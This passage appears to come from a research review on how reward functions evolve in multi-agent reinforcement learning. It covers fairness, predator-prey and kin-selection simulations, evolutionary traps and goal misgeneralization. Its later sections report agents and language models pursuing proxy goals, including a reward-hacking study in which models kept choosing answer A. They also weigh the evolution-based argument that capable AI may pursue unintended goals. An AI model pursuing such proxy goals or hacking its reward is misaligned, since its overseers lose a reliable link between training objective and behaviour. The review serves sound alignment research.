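In Cleanup, an agent that dislikes being ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this produces apples for others. In successful groups of five, two agents consistently did most of the cleaning. In Harvest, agents that disliked being behind fined those who ate too much. This kept the apples growing, but the fines used up much of what the group gained.

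A β of 0.05 is far below the threshold of 0.6 in the public goods game, but its effect accumulates because the penalty recurs at every step while the record of the agent's lead fades. If the record shrinks by 2.5% per step, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, being one apple ahead of everyone lowers the agent's reward by a total of about 2, which is more than the apple is worth.

The timing of the penalty also matters, since the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. Inequity aversion seems to help partly by turning a distant loss, such as a bare field, into an immediate penalty. A reward could do this for a solitary learner too, so success in these games does not show that fairness itself is necessary.

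### When selfish players can enter

Hughes and colleagues leave open whether evolution would produce such agents. They acknowledge that agents that dislike being ahead are easy to exploit, which is why these agents succeeded in Cleanup only when enough of the group shared that dislike.

In the four-player public goods game, whether a selfish mutant spreads depends on how quickly the others in its group stop contributing. Suppose nearly everyone in a large population is inequity-averse (α = β = 0.7), groups form at random, and members contribute until they notice a free-rider. A rare selfish mutant earns 2.2 per round while the others contribute and 1 per round after they stop. Most residents are in groups where everyone contributes, and they earn 1.6 per round. The mutant therefore spreads only if it can exploit its group for more than half of the rounds.

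Inequity aversion is harder to establish in a selfish population. A lone inequity-averse mutant has nobody to cooperate with, and it earns less than the selfish players whenever it contributes. Wang and colleagues' individual reward networks could have evolved an approximate form of inequity aversion, with one node responding to being ahead and the other to being behind, but agents with these networks still did not solve Cleanup under random matching.

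Agents that punish free-riders face a different problem, because the whole group benefits from the restraint they enforce. In Wang and colleagues' population of 50, tagging would give a very slight advantage through spite alone, since the target loses 50 points for every 1 the tagger loses, just above the ratio of 49 that spite requires. In a larger population, the tagger would need to regain that point from its own share of a better harvest. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) found in *Reward and punishment* that in simplified public goods games, neither punishment nor reward led to cooperation unless players could acquire a reputation.

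### Learning to divide equally

Selfish learners can also arrive at fair splits. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two Q-learners took turns as proposer and responder in the ultimatum game. They could choose low, middle or high offers and demands, and they remembered the previous round. Fair splits became common when the learners updated their value estimates slowly and weighted future rewards heavily.

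A patient responder can gain by rejecting low offers. Suppose a responder is offered 0.2 each round but could secure permanent equal splits by rejecting offers for a few rounds. Rejecting is worthwhile with a discount factor of 0.9 if it takes at most eight rejections, but with a discount factor of 0.5 only if one is enough. Such learners need no reward for fairness to reject low offers, and their rewards do not evolve.

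Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* combines learning with selection between selfish and inequity-averse players. Pairs repeatedly play the Nash demand game, in which both players demand a share at the same time and get nothing if their demands together exceed the total. They learn by fictitious play, choosing the best reply to the frequencies of their partner's past demands. Selection then acts on the amounts they earn, not on their utilities.

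In one version, players can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 out of 10. Inequity-averse players subtract a quarter of the difference between the two payoffs from their own. Against a partner who demands either 5 or 7.5, a selfish player lowers its demand to 2.5 once it expects the partner to demand 7.5 more than half of the time. An inequity-averse player keeps demanding 5 until it expects 7.5 more than 71% of the time, because it values a small share less when the partner gets a large one. This makes it harder to push into a bad deal, even though it never intends to influence its partner.

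Inequity-averse players took over from any starting mixture that contained them, under every selection process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster. Torsell attributes this to how quickly different pairs learned to agree and which agreements they reached. Earlier models without learning gave less robust results. Torsell cites Kim and Lee (2023), where inequity aversion evolved in a related bargaining game when players knew each other's types, but not reliably when they were uncertain about them.

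Torsell's result does not carry over directly to social dilemmas. In the Nash demand game, even a selfish player's best reply to a partner who demands half is to demand half. Inequity aversion only helps players reach that equal split. In the public goods game, a selfish player gains by withholding its contribution whatever the others do, so a preference for fairness has to outweigh that gain every time the player contributes.

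## Which rewards evolve when only births and deaths select?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a fitness score, such as a player's own return or its group's. Nature has no such score, and a simulation doesn't need one either. Agents can instead reproduce when they have enough energy and die when they run out, as in Ackley and Littman's world.

Under this implicit selection, fitness still exists, but nobody calculates it. If carriers of a reward give birth with probability B per step and die with probability D, they live 1/D steps and leave B/D offspring on average. In a population of constant size, B/D averages 1. If a mutant reward made its carriers live 5% longer and food were unlimited, it would have about 130 times as many carriers after 100 generations. When food is limited, the carriers eat food that others would have eaten, so births fall or deaths rise for everyone.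 Once the mutant reward has taken over, its B/D is back to 1, while any remaining carriers of the old reward have a B/D of about 0.95 and are dying out. A reward can therefore spread without making the population better off.

### Rewards for eating and moving

Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya built such a world for *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*. Round agents push themselves through a walled space that holds up to 100 food items, each worth 1 unit of energy. An agent uses 0.001 units per step to stay alive and about 0.0023 more when it moves at full force, so one item lasts 1,000 steps for an idle agent and about 300 for an agent always moving at full force.

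At every step, an agent with energy e and age t dies with probability

0.01/[1 + 0.02 exp(0.2e)] + 2 × 10⁻⁷ exp(4 × 10⁻⁶ t),

and has a child with probability

0.0004/[1 + exp(−0.1e)].

The first term of the death formula represents hunger, and the other represents ageing. The hunger term is about 1% per step for an agent with no energy and below 0.02% for one with 40 units. Energy can at most double the chance of a birth, from 0.0002 to 0.0004, so eating well benefits an agent mainly by lengthening its life. A child also takes 40% of its parent's energy, so the children of well-fed parents start with more.

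Only the reward evolves. Every newborn starts with a random policy and learns from

reward = w_food × items eaten + 0.01 × w_act × force used.

The child inherits both weights with random mutations. Half of these mutations are smaller than 0.02, but about one in 160 is larger than 2. Weights stay between −10 and 10.

Kanagawa and Doya started with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero and ran the simulation for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. In all five runs, nearly all of the last 5,000 agents had a positive food weight, usually above 4. The size of the weights is weak evidence of selection, because mutation alone eventually pushes them towards the limits. Their shared sign is better evidence, because if each run had drifted in a random direction, all five would have ended up positive only one time in 32.

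The weight on movement became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for moving helps newborns, who have not yet eaten and so have no food reward to learn from. The same reward wastes the energy of adults that already know how to forage. Like the bird's bonus for neglected corridors, this reward may compensate for a limit in how the agents learn.

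Changing the food supply changed the results:

| Environment | Average lifetime (steps) | Meals per 1,000 steps | Evolved food weight | Evolved movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | 1.0 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
| Larger space | 5,718 | 0.8 | Strongly positive | Similar, but somewhat lower |
| Smaller space | 120,668 | 4.5 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
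| Food in the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Little change | Little change |
| Food moves between corners | 6,794 | 0.96 | Strongly positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |

When food is easy to find, agents survive whatever they learn, so selection barely acts on the reward. Hardship alone does not explain the negative movement weights in the last row, since those agents had lifetimes and meal counts close to the baseline. Kanagawa and Doya argue that learning matters more when food moves, and that this favours rewards that lead agents to save energy.

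They also added poor food, which gave only 0.2 units of energy, or poisonous food, which took energy away. The weight for ordinary food stayed positive, but the weight for poor food ranged from negative to positive. A negative weight could help agents concentrate on better food. The weight for poisonous food was positive in most runs, which is harder to explain as an adaptation. Agents with a higher reward for ordinary food could apparently survive some poisoning. An evolved reward may therefore be a poor guide to what is good for the agent, even in the environment where it evolved.

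### Fear and company

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added a second species. Prey eat food items, and predators eat prey and gain 60% of their energy. Both species inherit four reward weights and learn their policies from scratch:

reward = w_eat × items eaten + 0.01 × w_act × effort + 0.1 × w_prey × nearness of prey + 0.1 × w_pred × nearness of predators.

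Nearness refers to the closest animal in view and ranges from 0 if there is none to 1 on contact. If w_pred is −20, a prey animal that sees a predator at a nearness of 0.5 loses 1 point of reward at every step, which works like fear.

In five runs of about ten million steps, prey went through roughly 500 generations and predators through 50. Many prey evolved a fear of predators, but in two runs most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing them. In most runs, prey also evolved positive rewards for seeing each other, and these rewards were strong in the same two runs.

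In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. One mostly had positive reward weights for predators and lived in larger groups. The other feared predators, turned away from them more sharply and was more often alone. The fearful lineage became larger after eight to nine million steps. Kanagawa and Doya interpret the split as two defences that can coexist, although the run may have ended while one lineage was still replacing the other.

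A reward for company depends on where other prey are, not on what they receive, and an animal may join a group only because it is safer there. The reward formula has no input for another animal's energy or survival, so mutation could not have produced an other-regarding preference.

When predators had larger mouths and caught prey more easily, prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for company. When there was less food, more prey came to dislike company, perhaps because neighbours compete for food. When the food regrowth rate rose from 0.4 to 0.6 items per step, the average number of prey fell from 375 to 342 and that of predators rose from 18.5 to 25.4.

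Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with fixed pits that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched them. In all five surviving runs, agents evolved to find pits rewarding rather than to fear them, probably because uneaten food collected around them. Unlike predators, pits don't hunt or multiply, and they often don't kill (some agents survived three or four collisions), so the experiment doesn't show which difference prevented fear.

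In other predator-prey simulations, researchers set the rewards. Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas (2020), in *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem on Large-scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave predators 1 point for a capture and prey −1 for being caught. The only traits that evolved were speed in both species, attack strength in predators and resilience in prey. Parents were chosen at random from the living agents, so agents that survived longer had more chances to reproduce. After 200,000 steps, average attack and resilience reached about 5 and 5.5 when agents learned their behaviour, compared with about 3.5 when they acted at random. Learning can thus strengthen selection on inherited traits even when the reward stays fixed.

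### When success changes only where agents live

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that higher incomes led to larger populations. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to train agents. Each species has one policy network, which all its members share and improve by reinforcement learning. The members are spread across separate copies of a game, called islands. Success changes only how many members of a species live on each island; neither the reward nor the policy evolves.

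A species places each member on island i with probability μ(i), which is proportional to exp(w_i). After an episode, let φ_i be its members' average return on that island. Written out for one island j, the update is

w_j → w_j + α μ(j)[A_j − Ā], where A_j = φ_j − η log μ(j)

and Ā is the average of A over the islands, weighted by μ. The species moves towards islands where it does better than its own average. The term with η keeps some members on the others.

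Suppose a species of 960 splits evenly between two islands and earns 12 on the first and 8 on the second. With α = 0.1, the first island's weight rises by 0.1 and the second's falls by 0.1. The expected population changes from 480 on each island to about 528 on the first and 432 on the second. Leibo and colleagues used much smaller steps, with α at most 0.0001.

An experiment in a game called Clamity tested whether crowding helps agents explore. Young clams swim until they choose to settle, then grow a shell and collect food for the rest of the episode. Settling at once gives a reliable reward, but much better feeding sites lie more than ten steps away. Agents that trained alone settled at once, and a bonus for curiosity did not reliably change this. On crowded islands, touching shells collect nothing, so clams learned to spread out and found the better sites. These clams still used the better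 sites when tested alone. Training in a fixed group of 32 also worked, but less consistently, and those agents later lost the skill.

The other game has two types of shrub, and an agent earns more by repeatedly eating the same type. Each type suppresses the other's growth, so agents that eat one type help those that eat the other. Four species with separate policies earned more than one species with a single policy, which had to represent both diets and when to use each.

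In one version, a specialist in the rarer shrub could earn a reward of up to 250 per meal, and a specialist in the common one only 8. Leibo and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone wants the better role, but agents in both roles do better when both are filled. Selection could not remove a species in the worse role, since each species always had 240 members across all the islands. The method therefore can't show whether free-riders would displace cooperators.

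### Restraint when food can run out

In Kanagawa and Doya's world without predators, food grows back at the same rate however much agents leave, so restraint has no collective benefit. When food grows from other food, as in Harvest, eating can reduce future growth, and restraint can benefit the group.

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, simulated a world where only births and deaths select, with up to 1,000 agents for a million steps. The simulation is non-episodic, meaning the environment never resets, so later generations live in the environment that earlier ones left. There is no reward, and the policy itself evolves as offspring copy their parent's network weights with small mutations. The weights don't change during an agent's life, but the network has a memory that lets the agent adjust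 to what it has seen.

In the run that Hamon and colleagues analysed most closely, early agents travelled widely and ate so much that most of the map stayed bare. Agents that moved little and waited near patches of food then became common alongside the travellers. To test for restraint, the researchers put 50 evolved agents, one at a time, into small worlds where food did not regrow. Nine of them left more food uneaten when it was plentiful. When offspring could appear and compete, average consumption rose, although agents later slowed down again.

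This restraint need not be a sacrifice. An agent loses 0.025 units of energy per step, gains 1 from each item it eats and can store only 3. One item every 40 steps is enough to maintain its energy, and eating when its store is full adds no energy. An agent that waits beside food can keep it as a reserve for itself.

Whether leaving food pays also depends on who eats it later. Suppose an item is worth 1 now, or 2 later if the agent lets it spread, and the agent gets the later harvest with probability q. If nobody else matters to selection, waiting pays when 2q > 1. If a neighbour with relatedness r gets the harvest otherwise, waiting pays when

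2[q + (1 − q)r] > 1.

With q = 0.4, the left side is 0.8 among unrelated neighbours and 1.16 if r is 0.3. Depletion can therefore favour overuse among unrelated neighbours and restraint among relatives. In the simulation, offspring start on their parent's cell, so neighbours are often kin. Hamon and colleagues suggest that kin selection may have reduced greed, but they did not test this.

### Parents that feed their young

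In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) studied kin selection in a similar world, where agents could give food to each other. They placed 2,000 agents with random networks on a 100 × 100 grid. Here too, only policy weights evolved, and agents neither learned nor received rewards.

A plant gives 20 units of energy. Agents lose 0.1 units per step and 1 more for any action other than staying idle. An agent with at least 85 units can reproduce, which uses 30 of them, and its child appears in the nearest empty square. Agents younger than 100 steps are infants and cannot reproduce. An agent can also feed a neighbour it is facing, which transfers 20 units. Agents can see which others are infants and which are their own children.

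Children are nearly exact copies of their parents, so relatedness is close to 1, and feeding a child should spread whenever it helps the child more than it harms the parent. To vary this difference, Taylor-Davies and colleagues made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from food, or by making their attempts to eat or move sometimes fail. They ran 20 populations at each setting for 500,000 steps and measured how much longer infants lived if someone fed them.

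Agents fed others more often, and favoured their own children more strongly, where feeding lengthened infants' lives more. This benefit explained 25% of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding, but only 12% of the variation in the logarithm of favouritism, measured as the share of feedings that involved an agent's own child minus the share of encounters that did. But populations that fed more also favoured their own children much more strongly, and favouritism accounted for 71% of the variation in feeding.

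Removing the signal that identified an agent's own children weakened these relationships, and placing newborns at random weakened them more. Taylor-Davies and colleagues conclude that staying near kin mattered more than recognising them. But random placement also removes most opportunities to feed a child, so the comparison does not show how well parents would do by feeding any infant nearby.

Feeding one's own young also evolves more easily than cooperation in a social dilemma, because a parent gains descendants when its children survive. Biologists often count such care as part of the parent's reproduction. The experiment shows that this care can evolve without a fitness score, but it does not show that concern for more distant relatives or strangers would.

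It also doesn't show that a reward for caring would evolve. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* proposes a hand-written reward for worlds with births and deaths, which gives an agent an extra point for each living relative, multiplied by their genetic similarity. Researchers could instead let agents learn in a world like that of Taylor-Davies and colleagues, and let mutation change how rewarding they find a child's survival. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), even the ability to reproduce has to evolve. Its agents are programs that spend limited energy on computing, interacting and copying themselves, and their behaviour also evolves directly.

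### Competition between relatives

Birth near the parent raises relatedness between neighbours but, as in other cases of limited dispersal, it also makes relatives compete with each other.

Suppose helping reduces the helper's expected number of surviving offspring by c and raises a neighbour's by b. If the population cannot grow, the extra b − c survivors displace the same number of other individuals. Let d be the helper's relatedness to those it displaces. Helping then spreads when

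rb − c − d(b − c) > 0.

With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.5, the result depends on where the competition takes place:

| Displaced individuals | d | Left side | Helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the population | 0 | 0.5 | spreads |
| A mixture of kin and others | 0.25 | 0 | neutral |
| Neighbours as closely related as the recipient | 0.5 | −0.5 | declines |

If d equals r, the left side is −(1 − r)c. Costly helping then never spreads among imperfectly related neighbours, however large the benefit.

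The simulations differ in where this competition occurs. In Kanagawa and Doya's first world, a child appears at a random spot near its parent, typically within about a tenth of the width of the space. The birth fails if all ten spots the program tries are occupied, so a crowded family limits its own growth. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' agents compete locally for plants, but none can reproduce while the population is at its limit of 2,500. At that limit, an extra survivor can prevent a birth anywhere on the grid, which makes d smaller and helping easier to evolve.

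None of these studies measured d. Researchers could estimate it by varying how far offspring are born from their parents and recording how closely neighbours are related, which individuals get food and whose births fail.

### Runs that end in extinction

A population that selects itself can also die out, which makes these results sensitive to parameters. In the 2024 study, Kanagawa and Doya varied the energy that agents use and ran each setting ten times for about a million steps:

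| Energy used to stay alive, per step | Energy used per unit of force | Runs that went extinct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0% |
| 0.0015 | 0.00002 | 30% |
| 0.002 | 0.00002 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.00003 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.00004 | 100% |

They chose the first setting for their main experiments. Three of Hamon and colleagues' five runs collapsed after several generations. Patient foragers lasted throughout one of their two detailed runs but appeared only occasionally in the other, where agents kept the map almost bare.

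In the predator-prey study, Kanagawa and Doya excluded runs that ended in extinction from their main comparisons. They used five of six runs at the lowest food supply, but only five of thirteen at the highest. With large-mouthed predators, one of six runs ended in extinction. Agents in the same run are similar because they share ancestors, so each run gives one independent result even if it has thousands of agents, and each setting has only five such results.

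The exclusions matter most for interpreting the predators' apparent restraint. Predators with large mouths evolved a negative reward for eating in most of the surviving runs. In the run that ended in extinction, predators had a high reward for eating just before the prey population crashed and the predators starved. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that disliking food may help predators hunt sustainably.

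But a greedy predator could still leave more offspring than its neighbours until the prey ran out. If greed destroys some populations and researchers analyse only the rest, the survivors will look restrained even if selection within each population favours greed. Extinction also can't favour restraint here as it does in models of competing groups, because each run is a separate world and a restrained population never spreads into the space that a greedy one leaves empty. Researchers could test whether restraint persists against greed by adding a few greedy predators to a restrained population and including every extinction in the results.

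## Do evolved rewards still serve fitness in new environments?

An evolved reward is a proxy for fitness. Selection acts only on what happens while the reward evolves. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour during that time leave the same number of copies, even if they would produce different behaviour in other environments.

Suppose agents always play the donation game with siblings, so r is 0.5, and they evolve a weight of 0.5 on their partner's payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping changes an agent's reward by 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent learns to help. Other rewards would have worked just as well. An agent could weight each partner's payoff by its relatedness to that partner, or it could ignore the partner's payoff and get a bonus of 1.5 whenever it helps. The table shows how helping changes each reward, and compares this with rb − c, which determines whether helping spreads:

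| | Siblings, b = 3 | Strangers, b = 3 | Siblings, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Weight equal to relatedness | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Bonus of 1.5 for helping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| rb − c | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |

Selection favors none of the three rewards over the others while the agents stay in the first column. Among strangers, an agent with the fixed weight still helps and loses 1 each time, so selfish mutants spread. If mutations are small, the weight may take a while to disappear, because an agent with a weight of 0.4 behaves the same way.

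Occasionally meeting strangers may not be enough for agents to evolve a reward for helping only siblings. If strangers make up 1% of partners, helping everyone has an average advantage of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.485 over never helping. Helping only siblings would raise this by just 0.01. Chance, or any loss of fitness from recognising siblings, could easily outweigh such a small difference.

### Evolutionary traps

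Animals usually can't directly perceive what will raise their fitness. Migratory birds, for example, have little time to choose a breeding site and, according to *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape*, may rely on cues such as vegetation, food and the presence of other birds. When the environment changes, a cue can start to attract animals to something that harms them. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, or an ecological trap when it affects habitat choice.

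*The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes aquatic insects that lay eggs on roads and buildings as perhaps the most compelling example. *Frequency and consequences of the collection of already parasitized caterpillars* gives examples from seabirds and wasps:

| Animal | What guides its choice | What changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquatic insects | Polarised light reflected by water | Roads and buildings reflect it more strongly than streams | The eggs die |
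| Albatrosses and other seabirds | The appearance of prey | Plastic objects look similar | Parents eat plastic and feed it to their chicks |
| Parasitoid wasps | Signs of a host for their eggs | An invasive species arrived | The host is unsuitable for their young |

A trap can also develop without new objects or species. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) bred spider mites for ten generations under three treatments that selected for different choices of host plant, and measured how the choice affected fitness before and after. The mites preferred cucumber to tomato throughout, but this preference had become maladaptive by the end. According to the paper's title, the trap arose from adaptation, so even an unchanged preference can become a worse guide to fitness as the rest of the animal evolves.

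How much fitness an animal loses depends on how the cue and the environment change. *Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2011) models these losses for animals that use cues to time activities such as migration and reproduction. In a made-up example, a bird uses day length to breed on day 100 every year, and the percentage of fitness it loses is 0.1 times the square of the number of days by which it misses the food peak. If the peak moves from day 100 to day 90, the bird loses 10% of its fitness, but its descendants could avoid this loss by evolving to respond to a shorter day. If the peak instead falls on day 90 or day 110 with equal probability, the average loss is also 10%, and no other response to day length would reduce it.

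These examples are only indirect evidence about rewards. An insect may fly towards polarised light by instinct, without learning from any reward. *Evolution of the polycrisis* treats eating too much sugar where it is plentiful as an evolutionary trap for people, which is a closer parallel because sweet food is rewarding. Documented traps also don't show how often evolved preferences fail, since researchers have looked for failures.

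### Three ways to fail

An agent can do badly in a new environment because its reward no longer tracks fitness, because its learned policy does not pursue that reward, or because its co-players have changed. These problems can occur together, but they need different remedies.

The reward of the agent that helps strangers no longer tracks fitness. The agent learns well, but each time it helps, it gains 0.5 in reward and loses 1 in fitness, so more learning only makes it help more reliably. To stop these losses, selection would have to change the reward. Similarly, a reward for movement makes skilled foragers waste energy.

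Suppose siblings always sat on the left while the agent was learning, and it learned to help whoever was on the left. If siblings move to the right and strangers to the left, the agent may help strangers instead of siblings, even if its reward correctly weights each partner's payoff by relatedness. It then loses both reward and fitness, and further learning could correct its behaviour.

New co-players can lower an agent's fitness even if the rules of the game stay the same. In the earlier example, an agent with an unselfish reward earned 2 per round with a matcher but −1 with a selfish partner. The outcome also depends on whether the new partners learn to cooperate or to exploit the agent more effectively.

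### Policies that pursue something else

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this in the video game CoinRun. An agent was trained to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

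These agents learned both a policy and an estimate of future reward. The estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there. It had apparently learned a policy of moving right, even though its estimate was highest at the wall. Wang and colleagues' agents also learned both, so their behaviour could fail to match even a well-chosen evolved reward.

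In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that failed when its partner changed. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that differed between episodes. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The trained agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

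Another of their experiments resembles Harvest, but with a single agent. The agent was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. As it became skilled, it chopped down nearly all of them and then got almost no reward for a long time. Because it kept learning, it eventually chopped mainly when at least seven trees were standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent chopped down every tree, so further learning could not help.

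Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples don't show how common it is. Later work has studied when it occurs.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied how often training contains situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and an agent pursuing the proxy gets the best possible return in all but a share α of levels. It can lose at most 1 in each of those levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible, then when α ≤ ε, training may end with an agent that pursues the proxy.

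They tested this with simulated mice in mazes. In one task, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys and open chests, but it could learn to collect keys for their own sake. With ordinary random sampling, about 10% of training levels had to separate the two goals in the corner and chest tasks, while 1% was enough in the dish task. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

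Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents more often on levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. Their most flexible method worked at every positive share they tested, down to one level in 100,000, when they calculated the best possible return exactly. When they estimated that return instead, the method did worse than random sampling in the chest task. Researchers who evolve rewards could similarly seek out partners against whom a reward performs especially badly.

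The order of training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Most agents learned to reach one object and then another. The agents then chose between pairs of objects, including combinations that none had seen in training. A single score per object predicted the more popular one in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour, and features of the first goal kept some of their value even when the second goal did not share them.

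Under population-based training, an agent's behaviour in a new environment may likewise reflect goals its copied policy learned under earlier rewards. But Brown and Young trained agents on only one or two goals, while Wang and colleagues paired each policy with a different reward network in nearly every episode.

Correct feedback does not remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that a system trained only on correct labels could learn to predict either the correct label or the label an engineer would give. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a similar ambiguity for language models by training them on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always A. They then tested the models with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose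 A 94% of the time and answered 31% of the questions correctly. When it was trained with shuffled answers instead, it chose A 26% of the time and answered 82% correctly. Some larger models still solved the problems after the always-A training.

Sometimes a model worked out the correct number and still chose A. After another 200 training steps with shuffled answers, some models recovered, but others kept some of their bias toward A. On a small set of questions about other subjects, two of the three runs with one model still chose A about 84% of the time. Further learning can therefore correct a policy in the situations covered in training while leaving the wrong goal in place elsewhere.

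### From human evolution to AI training

Some AI safety researchers use human evolution to argue that advanced AI systems may pursue unintended goals. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, compare evolution to a training process that produces a system with goals of its own, namely the human brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the comparison central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has roughly these steps:

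1. Evolution selected human ancestors for inclusive fitness.
2. It produced brains that pursue other things, such as food and sex, which led to fitness in ancestral environments.
3. People now pursue these things in ways that do not increase fitness, for instance by having sex with contraception.
4. AI training also selects systems by their results, without directly determining what goals they pursue.
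5. A capable AI system may therefore have goals that matched its training objective during training but lead elsewhere when it gains new options.

Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. It also combines two gaps that are separate in the two-timescale scheme, one between fitness and reward and the other between reward and the policy's behavior. Someone who enjoys sex with contraception may be pursuing an inherited reward quite successfully, although that reward no longer tracks fitness. In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the policy failed to pursue it. When developers write the reward themselves, only the second gap resembles the failure predicted in the argument.

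*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to the argument's first step because evolution has no goals, but accepts that the argument can be restated by treating evolution as a measure of performance. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that, if the analogy holds at all, AI systems should be more likely to do what training selected them to do. The sibling example supports this objection, because selection favoured helping and the agent goes on helping. But a developer who wanted the agent to help only siblings would still not get that behaviour.

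A stronger objection concerns the fourth step. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects a related prediction, that AI systems will suddenly gain abilities as humans did, by contrasting evolution with learning. Animals do not inherit what their parents learned, so evolution mostly shapes the reward system and other starting conditions for learning. Each step of AI training adjusts the network that produces the behaviour, which makes training more like learning within a lifetime. Developers can also choose the training data and retrain a system that behaves badly.

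However, direct training does not guarantee that a system learns the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues both trained behaviour directly and found policies that pursued something else. Retraining helps only if developers notice the problem and include the right situations, which Shah and colleagues consider hard to anticipate fully before a system is in use. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from evolution more than it weakens the conclusion.

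Other critics dispute the third step by pointing out that more than eight billion people are alive, so human motives still produce plenty of descendants. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* responds by asking whether readers would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. If people valued fitness for its own sake, they should gladly accept, but most would presumably refuse.

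This reply shows that people do not value fitness itself, but they could still have many children without valuing it. Population size doesn't settle the question either, because better food and medicine can make a population grow while most of its members have fewer children than they could. For AI, the success of humans so far suggests that a proxy can work well for a long time, and contraception shows that new options can weaken its link to the original objective. But human evolution is a single case, so controlled experiments with many runs are better evidence of how often goals fail to generalise.

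### Testing whether social rewards transfer

It is unclear whether anyone has trained new agents in one game with a social reward that evolved in another. The existing evidence comes mainly from hand-designed rewards and learned policies. The survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that whether an intrinsic reward leads to cooperation may depend on the task and environment. It also reports a study by Peysakhovich and Lerer in which a social reward made cooperation more likely even when only one of two players had it. A social reward may therefore still promote cooperation with some new partners, but this result does not show that an agent with the reward would do better than a selfish one.

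Wang and colleagues' reward networks would be a good first test of transfer, because they evolved different weights in Cleanup and Harvest. The networks from Cleanup seem to simply reward agents when others succeed, which could lead to over-picking in Harvest. The networks from Harvest might transfer better if they reward moderate eating by the group, because in Cleanup the group can eat only if someone cleans.

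A direct test would evolve several independent populations of reward networks in each game, and several more in both games together. Researchers would then freeze the networks and train agents from scratch with them in each game. The same training with a selfish reward would provide a baseline. To measure how well a reward transfers, researchers could calculate

transfer = (moved − selfish)/(local − selfish),

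where each term is the group's return with the moved reward, the selfish reward or a reward that evolved in the test game. If these returns in Harvest were 500, 400 and 900, for example, transfer would be 0.2. A negative value would mean that the moved reward did worse than selfishness.

Group return alone would not show whether the evolved reward still serves the fitness of the agent that has it. To test this, researchers would need to give one player the evolved reward and compare its own points with those of a selfish player in the same position. They should repeat the comparison with partners that are selfish, cooperate unconditionally, or have the same evolved reward, and let the partners learn in some runs but not in others.

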